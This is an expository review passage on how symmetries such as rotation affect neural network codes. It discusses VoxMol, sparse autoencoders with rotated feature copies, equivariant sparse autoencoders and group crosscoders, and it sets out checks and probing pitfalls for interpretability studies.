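Many designers train an ordinary network on randomly transformed examples instead of building in a symmetry. Hansen and colleagues tested whether this avoids the problem. They trained an ordinary convolutional classifier on MNIST with rotations, then made t-SNE plots of the codes from an intermediate layer. The classes were clearly separated when the test digits were upright but blurred together when the same digits were randomly rotated.

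The network was the same in both plots, so the difference came from the poses of the test digits. Hansen and colleagues call upright images a "poor man's" invariant representation because handwriting has a natural orientation that already aligns them. Most kinds of images have no such orientation.

The evidence is again visual, with no score for how well the classes separate. Some of the blurring may be unavoidable, since rotation makes 6 and 9 hard to distinguish in any representation. But training a classifier on rotated images only encourages its final output to stay the same when the input is rotated. The intermediate layers can still represent an upright 4 and a sideways 4 differently, as long as later layers give both the same label.

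*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) compares each layer's activations for ordinary images with its activations for slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies. The equivariance score measures how strongly linear combinations of the two sets of activations correlate. The invariance score also requires the matching combinations to have similar weights. Both scores are close to 1 if the activations do not change.

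In a ResNet-18 image classifier, invariance was only about 0.11 in the early layers. Training on transformed images raised the deepest layer's invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. The codes were still far from invariant, even though the test rotations were no larger than 15 degrees. The equivariance score is more lenient than the definition of equivariance used for built-in symmetries, because it accepts any linear relationship between the two sets of activations.

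Ordinary networks also make corrections harder. In an equivariant network, the designer knows how each transformation acts on the codes, so an analyst can sort them, align them or compute a quotient distance. An ordinary network may have no simple rule for how transformations act on its codes. *LEPA* (2026) gives an example from Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model that divides satellite images into patches and represents each patch with a vector. Rearranging the vectors as if the image had rotated moved the decoded patches to their new positions but left the contents of each patch at the original angle. To get the code of a rotated image from such a model, an analyst has to rotate the image and encode it again.

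### Rotated molecules in VoxMol

A network can also produce almost perfectly equivariant outputs from codes that are neither equivariant nor invariant. The molecule generator VoxMol is an ordinary convolutional network that represents a molecule as a three-dimensional grid of atomic densities. It is trained to remove noise from grids of randomly rotated molecules.

*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* tests VoxMol's outputs by comparing its reconstruction of a rotated molecule with a rotated copy of its reconstruction of the unrotated molecule. The two differed by less than the model's ordinary reconstruction error, even when it was trained on 1% of the data, about 11,000 molecules. An untrained network did not pass this test, so VoxMol had learned to rotate its outputs with its inputs.

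VoxMol's embeddings (latent codes) did not match as well. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, but embeddings of the same molecule at different angles had similarities well below 1. Training with rotations brought them closer but did not make them equal. The paper concludes that VoxMol learns redundant representations of the same molecule, which may be one reason it needs so many parameters.

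For comparison, the paper uses an equivariant version of the model built with e3nn, a software library for rotation-equivariant networks. This version gave rotated copies of a molecule identical embeddings. The paper describes this as the expected behaviour of an equivariant model, but an equivariant embedding would generally rotate with the molecule, and one that stays the same is invariant. The e3nn network as a whole was equivariant, so the compared embedding may have contained only its invariant features, but the paper does not specify which features it used.

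A low similarity between rotated copies, as in the VoxMol result, shows that an embedding is not invariant, but it can also occur when the embedding is perfectly equivariant. For example, a planar vector and the same vector after a quarter turn have a cosine similarity of 0.

A follow-up study tested the two properties separately. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, made three comparisons of VoxMol's codes:

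| Codes compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A molecule's code after rotating the code, and the code of the rotated molecule | 0.60 |
| The same molecule in different poses | 0.64 |
| Different molecules | 0.58 |

An equivariant code would score 1 in the first row and an invariant code would score 1 in the second, but VoxMol's codes did neither. The codes for two poses of one molecule were only slightly more similar than the codes for two different molecules, so a nearest-neighbour search on them could easily miss a rotated copy.

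The outputs were much more consistent. To measure this, Shen and colleagues rotated a molecule, ran the network and rotated the output back. With an equivariant network, every rotation would give the same result. Variation between the results accounted for about 80% of VoxMol's validation loss at the start of training and about 2% after 1,000 to 10,000 steps. It rose to 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps, mainly because the rest of the error kept falling. Testing only the outputs would therefore have given little warning about the codes.

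Other networks without strict equivariance have codes that respond differently to changes in pose. Shen and colleagues point out that EScAIP, which predicts forces on atoms, has exactly invariant codes because it computes them from invariant features. Its final step combines these codes with directions in space and can break the symmetry. They also argue that the final codes of Proteína, a protein generator, must be approximately equivariant, because a single linear layer turns them into nearly equivariant outputs. That argument covers only the part of the code that the linear layer uses, and the rest could depend on pose in some other way.

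The equivariance test on VoxMol has a similar gap. If the test rotates a code only by moving its vectors to new grid positions, it would miss a rule that also mixes the channels at each position. For example, a quarter turn might swap a channel that encodes horizontal bonds with one that encodes vertical bonds. Detecting such a rule would require learning it from pairs of codes, for instance by fitting a linear map from the codes of the original inputs to the codes of the rotated inputs.

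## Sparse autoencoders on symmetric data

The analyses so far treat a code as a single point in the latent space. Researchers also try to break activations down into features that a person can name, such as a curve, a shape or a texture, usually with a sparse autoencoder. On data with symmetries, the autoencoder can learn several features for the same concept, one for each pose.

### Activations as sums of features

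A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector of activations z as

z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction dᵢ represents one feature, and together the directions form the dictionary. The coefficient aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present in an input. It is never negative, and it is zero for most features. The vector b is the same for every input. An encoder computes the coefficients from z, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training minimizes the squared difference between z and its reconstruction. To keep the coefficients sparse, the designer either penalizes large ones or allows only the k largest to be nonzero.

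As *Position* (2025) explains, the dictionary can have more features than z has coordinates, because each input uses only a few features. A dictionary this large seems necessary because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and activations are sparse sums of these directions.

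### One entry for each orientation

Suppose the group acts linearly on the activations, as it does in the equivariant networks described earlier. Rotating the input then replaces z with gz. Leaving out b, if z = Σ aᵢdᵢ, then

gz = Σ aᵢ(gdᵢ)

The directions rotate while the coefficients stay the same, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary is fixed, may need a separate entry for every rotated copy of dᵢ.

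For example, let a concept have the direction (1, 0) in a pair of coordinates that rotates with the image. Quarter turns change this direction to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Coefficients cannot be negative, so representing each pose with a single active feature takes four dictionary entries. The sparse codes of the four poses are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Any two of these codes are √2 apart, which is also the distance between the codes of two unrelated concepts of the same strength. An analyst who compares images by their active features would find nothing in common between an object and its rotated copy.

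Continuous rotation allows even more dictionary entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, each active on its own arc, and adding more kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. These extra entries could leave too few for rarer concepts. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took up so much of the dictionary that an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

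The effect depends on the shape of the data. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and leave open whether crowding out happens in practice. With only four entries, an image's pose still determines which are active.

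Similar splitting occurs in language models for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that sparse autoencoders often spread such a concept over many features, each responding to part of its range. The reconstruction can be accurate even though no single feature reveals the overall structure.

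### Rotated curve detectors

Researchers knew about rotated copies of features before they applied sparse autoencoders to them. The best-known examples are in InceptionV1, an image classifier without built-in rotational symmetry. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of the network's layers, each of which responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. As a curve rotates, one neuron's response fades and another's grows.

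*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes this as approximate equivariance, because rotating the image roughly permutes the ten activations. The team found similar families for edges, lines and other patterns. Line detectors repeat after a half turn, because a line then looks the same. Some families are missing rotated copies. The team also trained a network in which half of the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design, and it learned its own curve detectors.

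Some of the gaps arose because researchers looked only at single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found additional curve features at several of the missing orientations. One neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which weakened as the sparsity penalty increased. The autoencoder thus covered more orientations, but each orientation was still a separate feature.

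Current vision transformers also have features tuned to orientation. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to several of these models and measured how sparse autoencoder features responded. Orientation-selective features were most common in the earlier layers. Their responses typically fell to half their peak at 15 to 40 degrees from the preferred orientation, so it takes several features to cover every angle.

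### Learned maps between activations

In a network without built-in symmetry, an analyst has to estimate from examples how a rotation acts on the activations. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Rotating the test images by 90 degrees raised its error rate from 43% to 75%. They then inserted a map that moved each feature to its rotated position and applied learned linear filters to mix the channels. The error was 44% with the map after the first convolutional layer and 53% with it after the fifth, so the linear map undid less of the rotation in deeper layers.

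Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, build on this idea. They reformulate the linear representation hypothesis so that the coefficients stay fixed when the input is transformed and a matrix ρ(g) transforms the feature directions:

ψ(gx) = Σ aᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ

Here ψ(x) is the network's activation vector for the input x. For an equivariant network with a linear action, this follows from the derivation above, but for other networks it is an assumption that experiments can test.

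To do so, they learned a matrix M that predicts the effect of a quarter turn, so that M² predicts a half turn and M³ three quarters. They measured the share of the variance in the rotated activations that M explained (R², where 1 is a perfect prediction). As a baseline, they predicted that the activations would not change at all. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the error M removed:

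| Network | Images | R² with M | R² with no transformation | Reduction in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN autoencoder | Synthetic shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| MLP autoencoder | Synthetic shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | Synthetic shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ZooBot | Galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

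The evidence for a linear rule is strongest in the CNN, a small convolutional network, and the MLP, which has only fully connected layers. Erdogan and Lucic trained both on rotated shapes. The vision transformer scored almost as high, at 0.981, but its activations changed so little that predicting no change already scored 0.950. In the galaxy and blood-cell models, the matrix M removed at most half of the baseline error. Adding reflections, with a second matrix to represent them, gave similar scores.

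### An invariant dictionary and a matrix

The method has two parts, which can be trained separately. One is a sparse autoencoder whose coefficients should be the same for every pose of an input. Its decoder reconstructs the activations for a reference pose. The other is the matrix M, which converts this reconstruction to the actual pose. If the input is p quarter turns from its reference pose, the full reconstruction is Mᵖ times the decoder's output.

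Erdogan and Lucic tried three ways to make the autoencoder invariant:

- **Canonical loss:** the autoencoder receives the activations of a transformed input and must reconstruct those of the reference pose.
- **Latent loss:** it reconstructs the reference pose as usual, with a penalty if the coefficients differ between poses.
- **Output loss:** the penalty instead applies to differences between the reconstructions.

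This method requires the user to supply p, whereas the model of Winter and colleagues predicts the pose. Supplying p is easy when the experimenter has rotated the images, but harder for new images in unknown poses.

The hypothesis also covers only transformations of the whole input. If one object in a picture turns while the others stay still, the new picture is not in the orbit of the old one, so the autoencoder may still need separate features for the object's different orientations.

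### A toy model with known features

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 16 dimensions and was a sum of features from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32, with one feature active on average. A fixed matrix transformed the activations, and in the main test, applying it four times restored the originals. Even 8 features in four orientations produce 32 directions, twice the number of dimensions.

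Erdogan and Lucic compared the equivariant autoencoders with ordinary ones of two sizes. The narrow ones had as many features as the equivariant autoencoders, and the wide ones had four times as many, enough for a separate copy of each feature in every orientation. The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. But as the number of true features grew, they became better than the ordinary ones at recovering the true directions and at detecting which features were active. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that the ordinary autoencoders learned directions that matched no true feature but helped to reconstruct many different inputs.

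The recovery score favours the equivariant method because it compares the learned directions only with the true features in their reference pose. Finding a feature in another orientation does not raise a narrow ordinary autoencoder's score. The detection score does not have this problem. The artificial data were also built to satisfy the hypothesis, so the test shows how well the method works when the hypothesis is true.

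The choice of reference pose had some effect. When Erdogan and Lucic chose the pose at random for each feature, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. With 32 features, the single most relevant coefficient detected a true feature with an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45.

### Probing shapes, galaxies and blood cells

For real networks, Erdogan and Lucic judged features by how well a small classifier, or probe, could use them to answer questions about an image. Each synthetic image contained one of eight shapes in each quadrant, and the 180 yes-or-no questions were about which shapes were present, where they were and how they were oriented. For each question, they kept only the most relevant features, reconstructed the activations from them and trained a probe on the reconstruction.

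The table gives F1 scores for quarter turns, averaged over the three networks, with up to eight active features per input. The equivariant autoencoder used the canonical loss:

| Question | Features kept | Ordinary, narrow | Ordinary, wide | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 1 | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.432 |
| Is this shape present? | 16 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 1 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.450 |
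| Is it present in this orientation? | 16 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.891 |

The gap is largest for orientation with one feature, but it may overstate the benefit. The equivariant reconstructions pass through M, apparently with the true value of p, so the probe receives the image's rotation from outside the dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder has to store the rotation in its features. Detecting whether a shape is present is a fairer comparison because the answer does not depend on rotation, and the advantage there is smaller.

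The equivariant autoencoders did better than the ordinary ones in almost every comparison on the shapes. One exception was a question about position under rotations and reflections, where the wide ordinary autoencoder scored 0.639 and the best equivariant one scored 0.599.

The tests on galaxies and blood cells avoid the problem with M because the probes used only the coefficients and the labels do not depend on pose. The galaxy dataset has 10,000 images in four classes, and the blood-cell dataset has 41,906 images of 18 cell types. Equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate probes on both. The latent loss was the least effective of the three losses on galaxies but the most effective on blood cells, so these results do not establish which one to use.

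All these results are averages over three random seeds. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a form of sparse probing was the most reliable measure tested for language models, but even it separated variants of one architecture poorly. Small differences between the three losses therefore mean little. Probes on the network's original activations were often better than probes on any of the autoencoders, although the equivariant features matched them on galaxies, so an analyst who only wants accurate predictions may not need a sparse autoencoder.

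### When better reconstruction is less useful

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error. On the galaxies and blood cells, ordinary autoencoders had the lowest error but gave worse probes than the equivariant ones. Of the three equivariant versions tested on galaxies, the one with the lowest error gave the worst probes. On the CNN and MLP, however, the equivariant autoencoders tended to do better on both measures.

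Part of the reason may be that storing pose improves an autoencoder's reconstruction but isn't needed for these labels. The reference pose may also matter. Galaxies have no natural upright orientation, so the reference is presumably just the angle of each image file. Two similar galaxies may appear a quarter turn apart. The canonical loss then has different targets for nearly the same activations, and the output with the lowest squared error is close to an average over poses. This would make reconstruction worse without harming a classification that ignores pose. Erdogan and Lucic do not test this explanation.

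Quarter turns also remove only part of the pose. The training copies don't include a galaxy rotated by 45 degrees, so its features may still differ from those of the original. The toy model included groups of up to 32 transformations, but the tests on real networks used only four or eight. Erdogan and Lucic leave larger and continuous groups to future work.

### Group crosscoders

Another approach keeps the rotated features separate and then groups them into families. It adapts the crosscoder, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations from several layers of a network using one set of coefficients and a different decoder for each layer. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) replaced the layers with transformed copies of an image.

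Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection, on the InceptionV1 layer that contains the ten curve detectors. The encoder receives the activations at one point in the original image. The decoder uses the resulting coefficients to predict the activations at the matching point in all 32 copies. Each dictionary entry has 32 blocks, one per copy, which show how the feature changes with each transformation. Rotating an entry only rearranges its blocks.

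To find features that are transformed copies of each other, Gorton measured the similarity between two entries fᵢ and fⱼ as

Sᵢⱼ = max over g in G of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ)

If entries i and j both have length 1, the squared quotient distance between them is 2 − 2Sᵢⱼ. Two curve detectors at different angles can therefore count as nearly identical even if their ordinary cosine similarity is low.

A UMAP plot based on this measure grouped the features into clusters that largely matched the families researchers had previously identified by hand. A plot of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, made with ordinary cosine similarity, separated the families less clearly. This comparison is visual, and the difference could come from the similarity measure as well as from the crosscoder. Comparing the blocks within an entry also revealed each feature's own symmetry. The blocks of a curve detector matched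 again only after a full turn, while those of a line detector matched after a half turn.

Erdogan and Lucic describe group crosscoders as invariant by construction, because training uses only one pose of each image as input. But the encoder can produce different coefficients if the same image is rotated. An analyst who wants to compare whole images would first have to combine the coefficients within each family.

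Unlike an equivariant sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder lets each feature change in its own way, so it does not need one linear map that works for all of them. But its dictionary grows with the size of the group. The InceptionV1 layer has 480 channels, so each entry in the crosscoder's dictionary contains 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers. An equivariant sparse autoencoder would need 480 numbers per feature, plus two 480 × 480 matrices shared by the whole dictionary.

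Neither Gorton nor Erdogan and Lucic tested their method on a network with built-in rotational symmetry. In such a network, the architecture specifies M, so an analyst would not have to learn it.

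## Checks for an interpretability study

An analyst can measure how much pose affects a set of codes by transforming the inputs and encoding them again. A full check has six steps:

1. Identify the group and how it acts on the layer under study.
2. Transform test inputs and confirm that their codes move as predicted.
3. Compare the spread of codes within objects with the spread between objects.
4. Choose an invariant that suits the question.
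5. Repeat the analysis with the objects in fresh poses.
6. Report the distribution of poses.

### How the group acts on a layer

Sorting, alignment and quotient distances all rely on knowing the matrix ρ(g) that describes how a transformation g changes the codes. This matrix can differ between layers of one network, as it does between the digit classifier's convolutions and its invariant final stages, so the analyst needs to test the layer that the study will use. Testing the output instead can mislead, because a network can have nearly equivariant outputs but inconsistent codes, as VoxMol does.

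An equivariant layer can appear not to be equivariant if an analyst tests it with the wrong rule for how its output should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the example of a Sobel filter, which responds to changes in brightness along one direction. Turning an image upside down turns the filter's output upside down and also reverses its sign. An analyst who forgot the sign change would compare an output v with −v and find an error twice as large as the output.

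### Whether the codes move as predicted

If the architecture specifies ρ(g), the analyst can average the relative error over many inputs and transformations:

‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

An exactly equivariant layer has an equivariance error of zero, apart from rounding. Two perpendicular codes of equal length give an error of √2, or about 1.41, but unrelated codes can give a much smaller one if all codes share a large common part. The analyst should therefore compute the error for mismatched pairs too, comparing f(gx) with the transformed code of a different object. If mismatched pairs give almost as small an error as matched pairs, the small error is little evidence of equivariance.

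In an ordinary network, ρ(g) is unknown. The analyst can learn it from examples, as Erdogan and Lucic did, or use a score that does not require it. Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They subtract the mean code, tabulate the inner products between the codes of all pairs of inputs, and do the same for the rotated inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. An orthogonal ρ(g) preserves every inner product, so the tables match and CKA equals 1. A lower value rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal action, but a value of 1 does not prove that the codes follow any particular rule.

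They compared CKA with local equivariance error, an older measure that tracks how codes change under very small rotations and assumes a rule in advance. The networks all processed sets of points in the plane, and lower scores should mean better equivariance:

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotations | 0.370 | 0.009 |
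| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The older measure ranked the equivariant network last because the measure assumed the wrong rule, and ranked the untrained network first because that network's codes barely respond to any change in the input. The SEIS equivariance score from Lin and colleagues has a related limitation. It treats grid positions as features and channels as repeated observations, so it detects features that move across the image but not rotations that mix channels, as they do in steerable networks.

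CKA can fall close to its chance level when a nonlinear relabelling scrambles the codes without losing any information. It can also miss real damage, such as the slight blur from interpolation when an image is rotated by anything other than a quarter turn. For a layer equivariant to 16 rotations, Schlesinger and colleagues found that the direct error at these angles was two to three orders of magnitude larger than 1 − CKA. The direct error is therefore better when the rule is known.

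A comparison of raw images with their rotated copies, without a network, measured the error from interpolation alone. For these images, 1 − CKA was zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the layer's other angles. The layer's own 1 − CKA was about three times as high, but both fell to zero on a finer pixel grid, so neither was evidence of a fault in the layer.

### Spread within and between objects

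A code can pass the equivariance test perfectly and still give misleading distances. The spread ratio tests for this. It is the mean squared distance between codes of the same object in two random poses, divided by the mean squared distance between codes of different objects in random poses.

Suppose the codes of two objects rotate on circles of radius 1 and 2. Two random points on a circle of radius r have a mean squared distance of 2r², which is 2 for the first object and 8 for the second, so the average within-object spread is 5. Random points on different circles have a mean squared distance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the between-object spread is also 5 and the spread ratio is 1. On average, two codes of the same object are as far apart as two codes of different objects. Replacing each code with its length reduces the within-object spread to 0 and the between-object spread to 1, which is also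 the squared quotient distance.

If poses are uniform and the action is orthogonal, the earlier formula for average squared distances gives a general rule, where mᵢ is the mean code of object i:

between-object spread = within-object spread + average of ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖² over pairs of objects

The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the objects' mean codes differ little compared with the movement caused by pose. Raw distances are then unreliable, but the network may still represent the objects very differently, as in the example.

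A ratio near 0 is not enough to show that an invariant is useful, because a map that sends almost every code to the same point can also have a very small within-object spread. The analyst should report both spreads and their ratio, and check that different objects still have different outputs.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar score for networks that are only approximately invariant. The score is the average distance from an object's codes to their mean over poses, divided by the average distance between different inputs' codes. Without the division, doubling every code and halving the next layer's weights would double the score without changing the network's predictions.

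One study compared ordinary and equivariant image classifiers on digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees, leaving out the 9s. It scored invariance by dividing how far apart the codes for an image's rotated copies were by how far apart the codes for different images were. The equivariant networks' codes were more invariant by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity. Under cosine similarity, the equivariant networks still kept an image's rotated copies closer together, but the ordinary networks spread different images far enough apart to get the better ratio. A single score hides this difference, so a study should state which measure it uses and report both parts of the ratio.

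The score also depends on the layer. Untrained networks had the least invariant codes of the networks tested, yet their final predictions changed least under rotation. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks are insensitive to their input, in which case this stability would not mean that they recognise rotated objects.

### The trap for linear probes

Researchers often train a linear probe on a layer's codes to test whether they contain particular information. The probe can fail completely on equivariant codes even if they contain that information.

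Suppose that poses are uniform, the action is orthogonal, and the label y depends only on the object. A probe computes a·z + b from a code z. Split its weights into a part a₀ in the fixed subspace and a part a₁ perpendicular to it. Writing z = m + r, where r is the remainder, gives

a·z + b = (a₀·m + b) + a₁·r

The first term is the same in every pose, and the second averages to zero over poses. The average squared loss for one object is therefore

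(a₀·m + b − y)² + average of (a₁·r)²

Setting a₁ to zero removes the second term without changing the first, so the best probe uses only the fixed subspace. The same is true for logistic loss, the usual choice for classification. It is a convex function of the probe's output, so its average over poses is at least as large as its value at the average output. Setting a₁ to zero makes the probe give this average output in every pose.

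On the two circles, the fixed subspace contains only the origin, so the best probe ignores the code and always returns b. If the classes are equally common, it gives each a probability of 50%, although a threshold on the code's length separates them perfectly. The straight line that classifies two thirds of the points correctly is consistent with this result, because accuracy is not a convex loss and training with either loss does not produce that line.

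Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* that a linear classifier can label every pose of every object correctly only if it can also separate the objects' mean codes. The number of possible labellings therefore depends on the dimension of the fixed subspace, plus one for the intercept b.

Ten molecules can be labelled with two classes in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If each molecule has a nine-number code and appears in only one atom order, a linear classifier can generally produce all 1,024 labellings. If the classifier must assign a molecule the same class in every atom order, it can use only the sum of the code's entries. A threshold on ten different sums can produce only 20 labellings. Farrell and colleagues found that their theory matched the behaviour of intermediate layers in untrained and trained convolutional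 networks.

Penalizing large weights does not help. Lawrence and colleagues show that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared loss, gives the same solution whether it is trained on all transformed copies of the data or on the invariant features alone. On aligned data, however, a probe can use pose-dependent coordinates that happen to correlate with the label, and its accuracy may then fall sharply in other poses.

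A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that information is missing. A better test is to probe nonlinear invariants, such as lengths and inner products. A linear probe can use rotating coordinates when the label rotates with the object, as the direction of a molecule's dipole moment does.

### Fresh poses and the pose distribution

The best invariant depends on the question, as the corrections for reordering and rotation showed. After choosing one, the analyst should draw new random poses and repeat the whole analysis, including any fitting of axes or clusters. If the invariant and the network's equivariance are both exact, the result should stay the same up to rounding, as long as the software's random seeds are fixed. If the result changes, the invariant may be wrong, or the network may be only approximately equivariant.

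Testing a model only on molecules in their original poses can miss inconsistent predictions under rotation. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* trained versions of VoxMol to reconstruct molecules and predict their asphericity, a measure of how far a shape is from a sphere. In the original poses, the predictions of the version trained without rotations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the version trained with rotations. But the correlation between its predictions for rotated copies of the same molecules was only 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the version trained with rotations.

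A study should also report how the objects were posed during training and when the analyst collected the codes. If the source of the poses is unclear, the study should include a classifier test for alignment. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a clear plot reflects the network or the poses in which the objects were stored. If pose might be informative, the study can present results for both the original and randomised poses.

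### Apparently unused components in a molecular model

In *Deconstructing equivariant representations in molecular systems*, Lee, Galkin and Miret (2024) studied which parts of its embeddings an equivariant network uses. They trained a simple rotation-equivariant network to predict the energy of QM9 molecules and split its embeddings by spherical-harmonic degree. They then plotted each part with PHATE, a dimension-reduction method that starts from Euclidean distances, and coloured the points by a measure of molecular complexity.

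In a model with degrees 0 to 6, the degree-0 plot had the clearest structure, while the plots for degrees 1 to 3 looked formless. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had largely ignored these components.

The plots do not justify this conclusion, because those for degrees above 0 appear to depend on how the molecules are oriented. The paper describes applying PHATE directly to all 2l + 1 coordinates of each feature and mentions no step that takes lengths or aligns the molecules. Only degree 0 has invariant coordinates, so the comparison favored it. With random orientations, the other plots could look formless even if the lengths of their features tracked molecular complexity perfectly.

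Pose may not be the whole explanation, because the plots for degrees 4 and above also depended on orientation yet showed some structure. QM9's molecules are strongly aligned, so this structure could partly reflect how the dataset orients particular shapes. Plotting the lengths and inner products of the features within each degree would help separate these explanations. With 16 channels, that gives 136 invariant numbers per degree.

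The choice of layer can also mislead the analysis. The model calculates energy from degree-0 features alone, so the higher-degree features in its last layer cannot affect the prediction. Those in earlier layers can still affect it, because the network can combine two higher-degree features into a degree-0 one, as an inner product turns two vectors into a number. A plot of the final embeddings cannot show whether this happened.

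Lee and colleagues also trained models with different sets of degrees, which gives evidence that does not depend on the plots. These models all had 16 channels:

| Degrees in the model | Test error after 30 epochs | Test error after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.24 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.73 | Not reported |
| 0 and 3 to 6 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Leaving out degrees 1 and 2 improved the predictions, so a model can do well without them. A model trained with them may still use them, since the model trained without them may have learned a different solution. The paper also lists only one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance. A more direct test would set the degree-1 features in an earlier layer of the full trained model to zero and measure how much the predicted energies change.

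In slides about the work, Lee, Galkin and Miret show similar plots for a pretrained MACE potential on 10,000 structures and describe degrees 1 and 3 as "largely unstructured". The slides do not mention an invariant step either. Rotating the structures at random and repeating the plots would show how much the plots depend on the structures' orientation.
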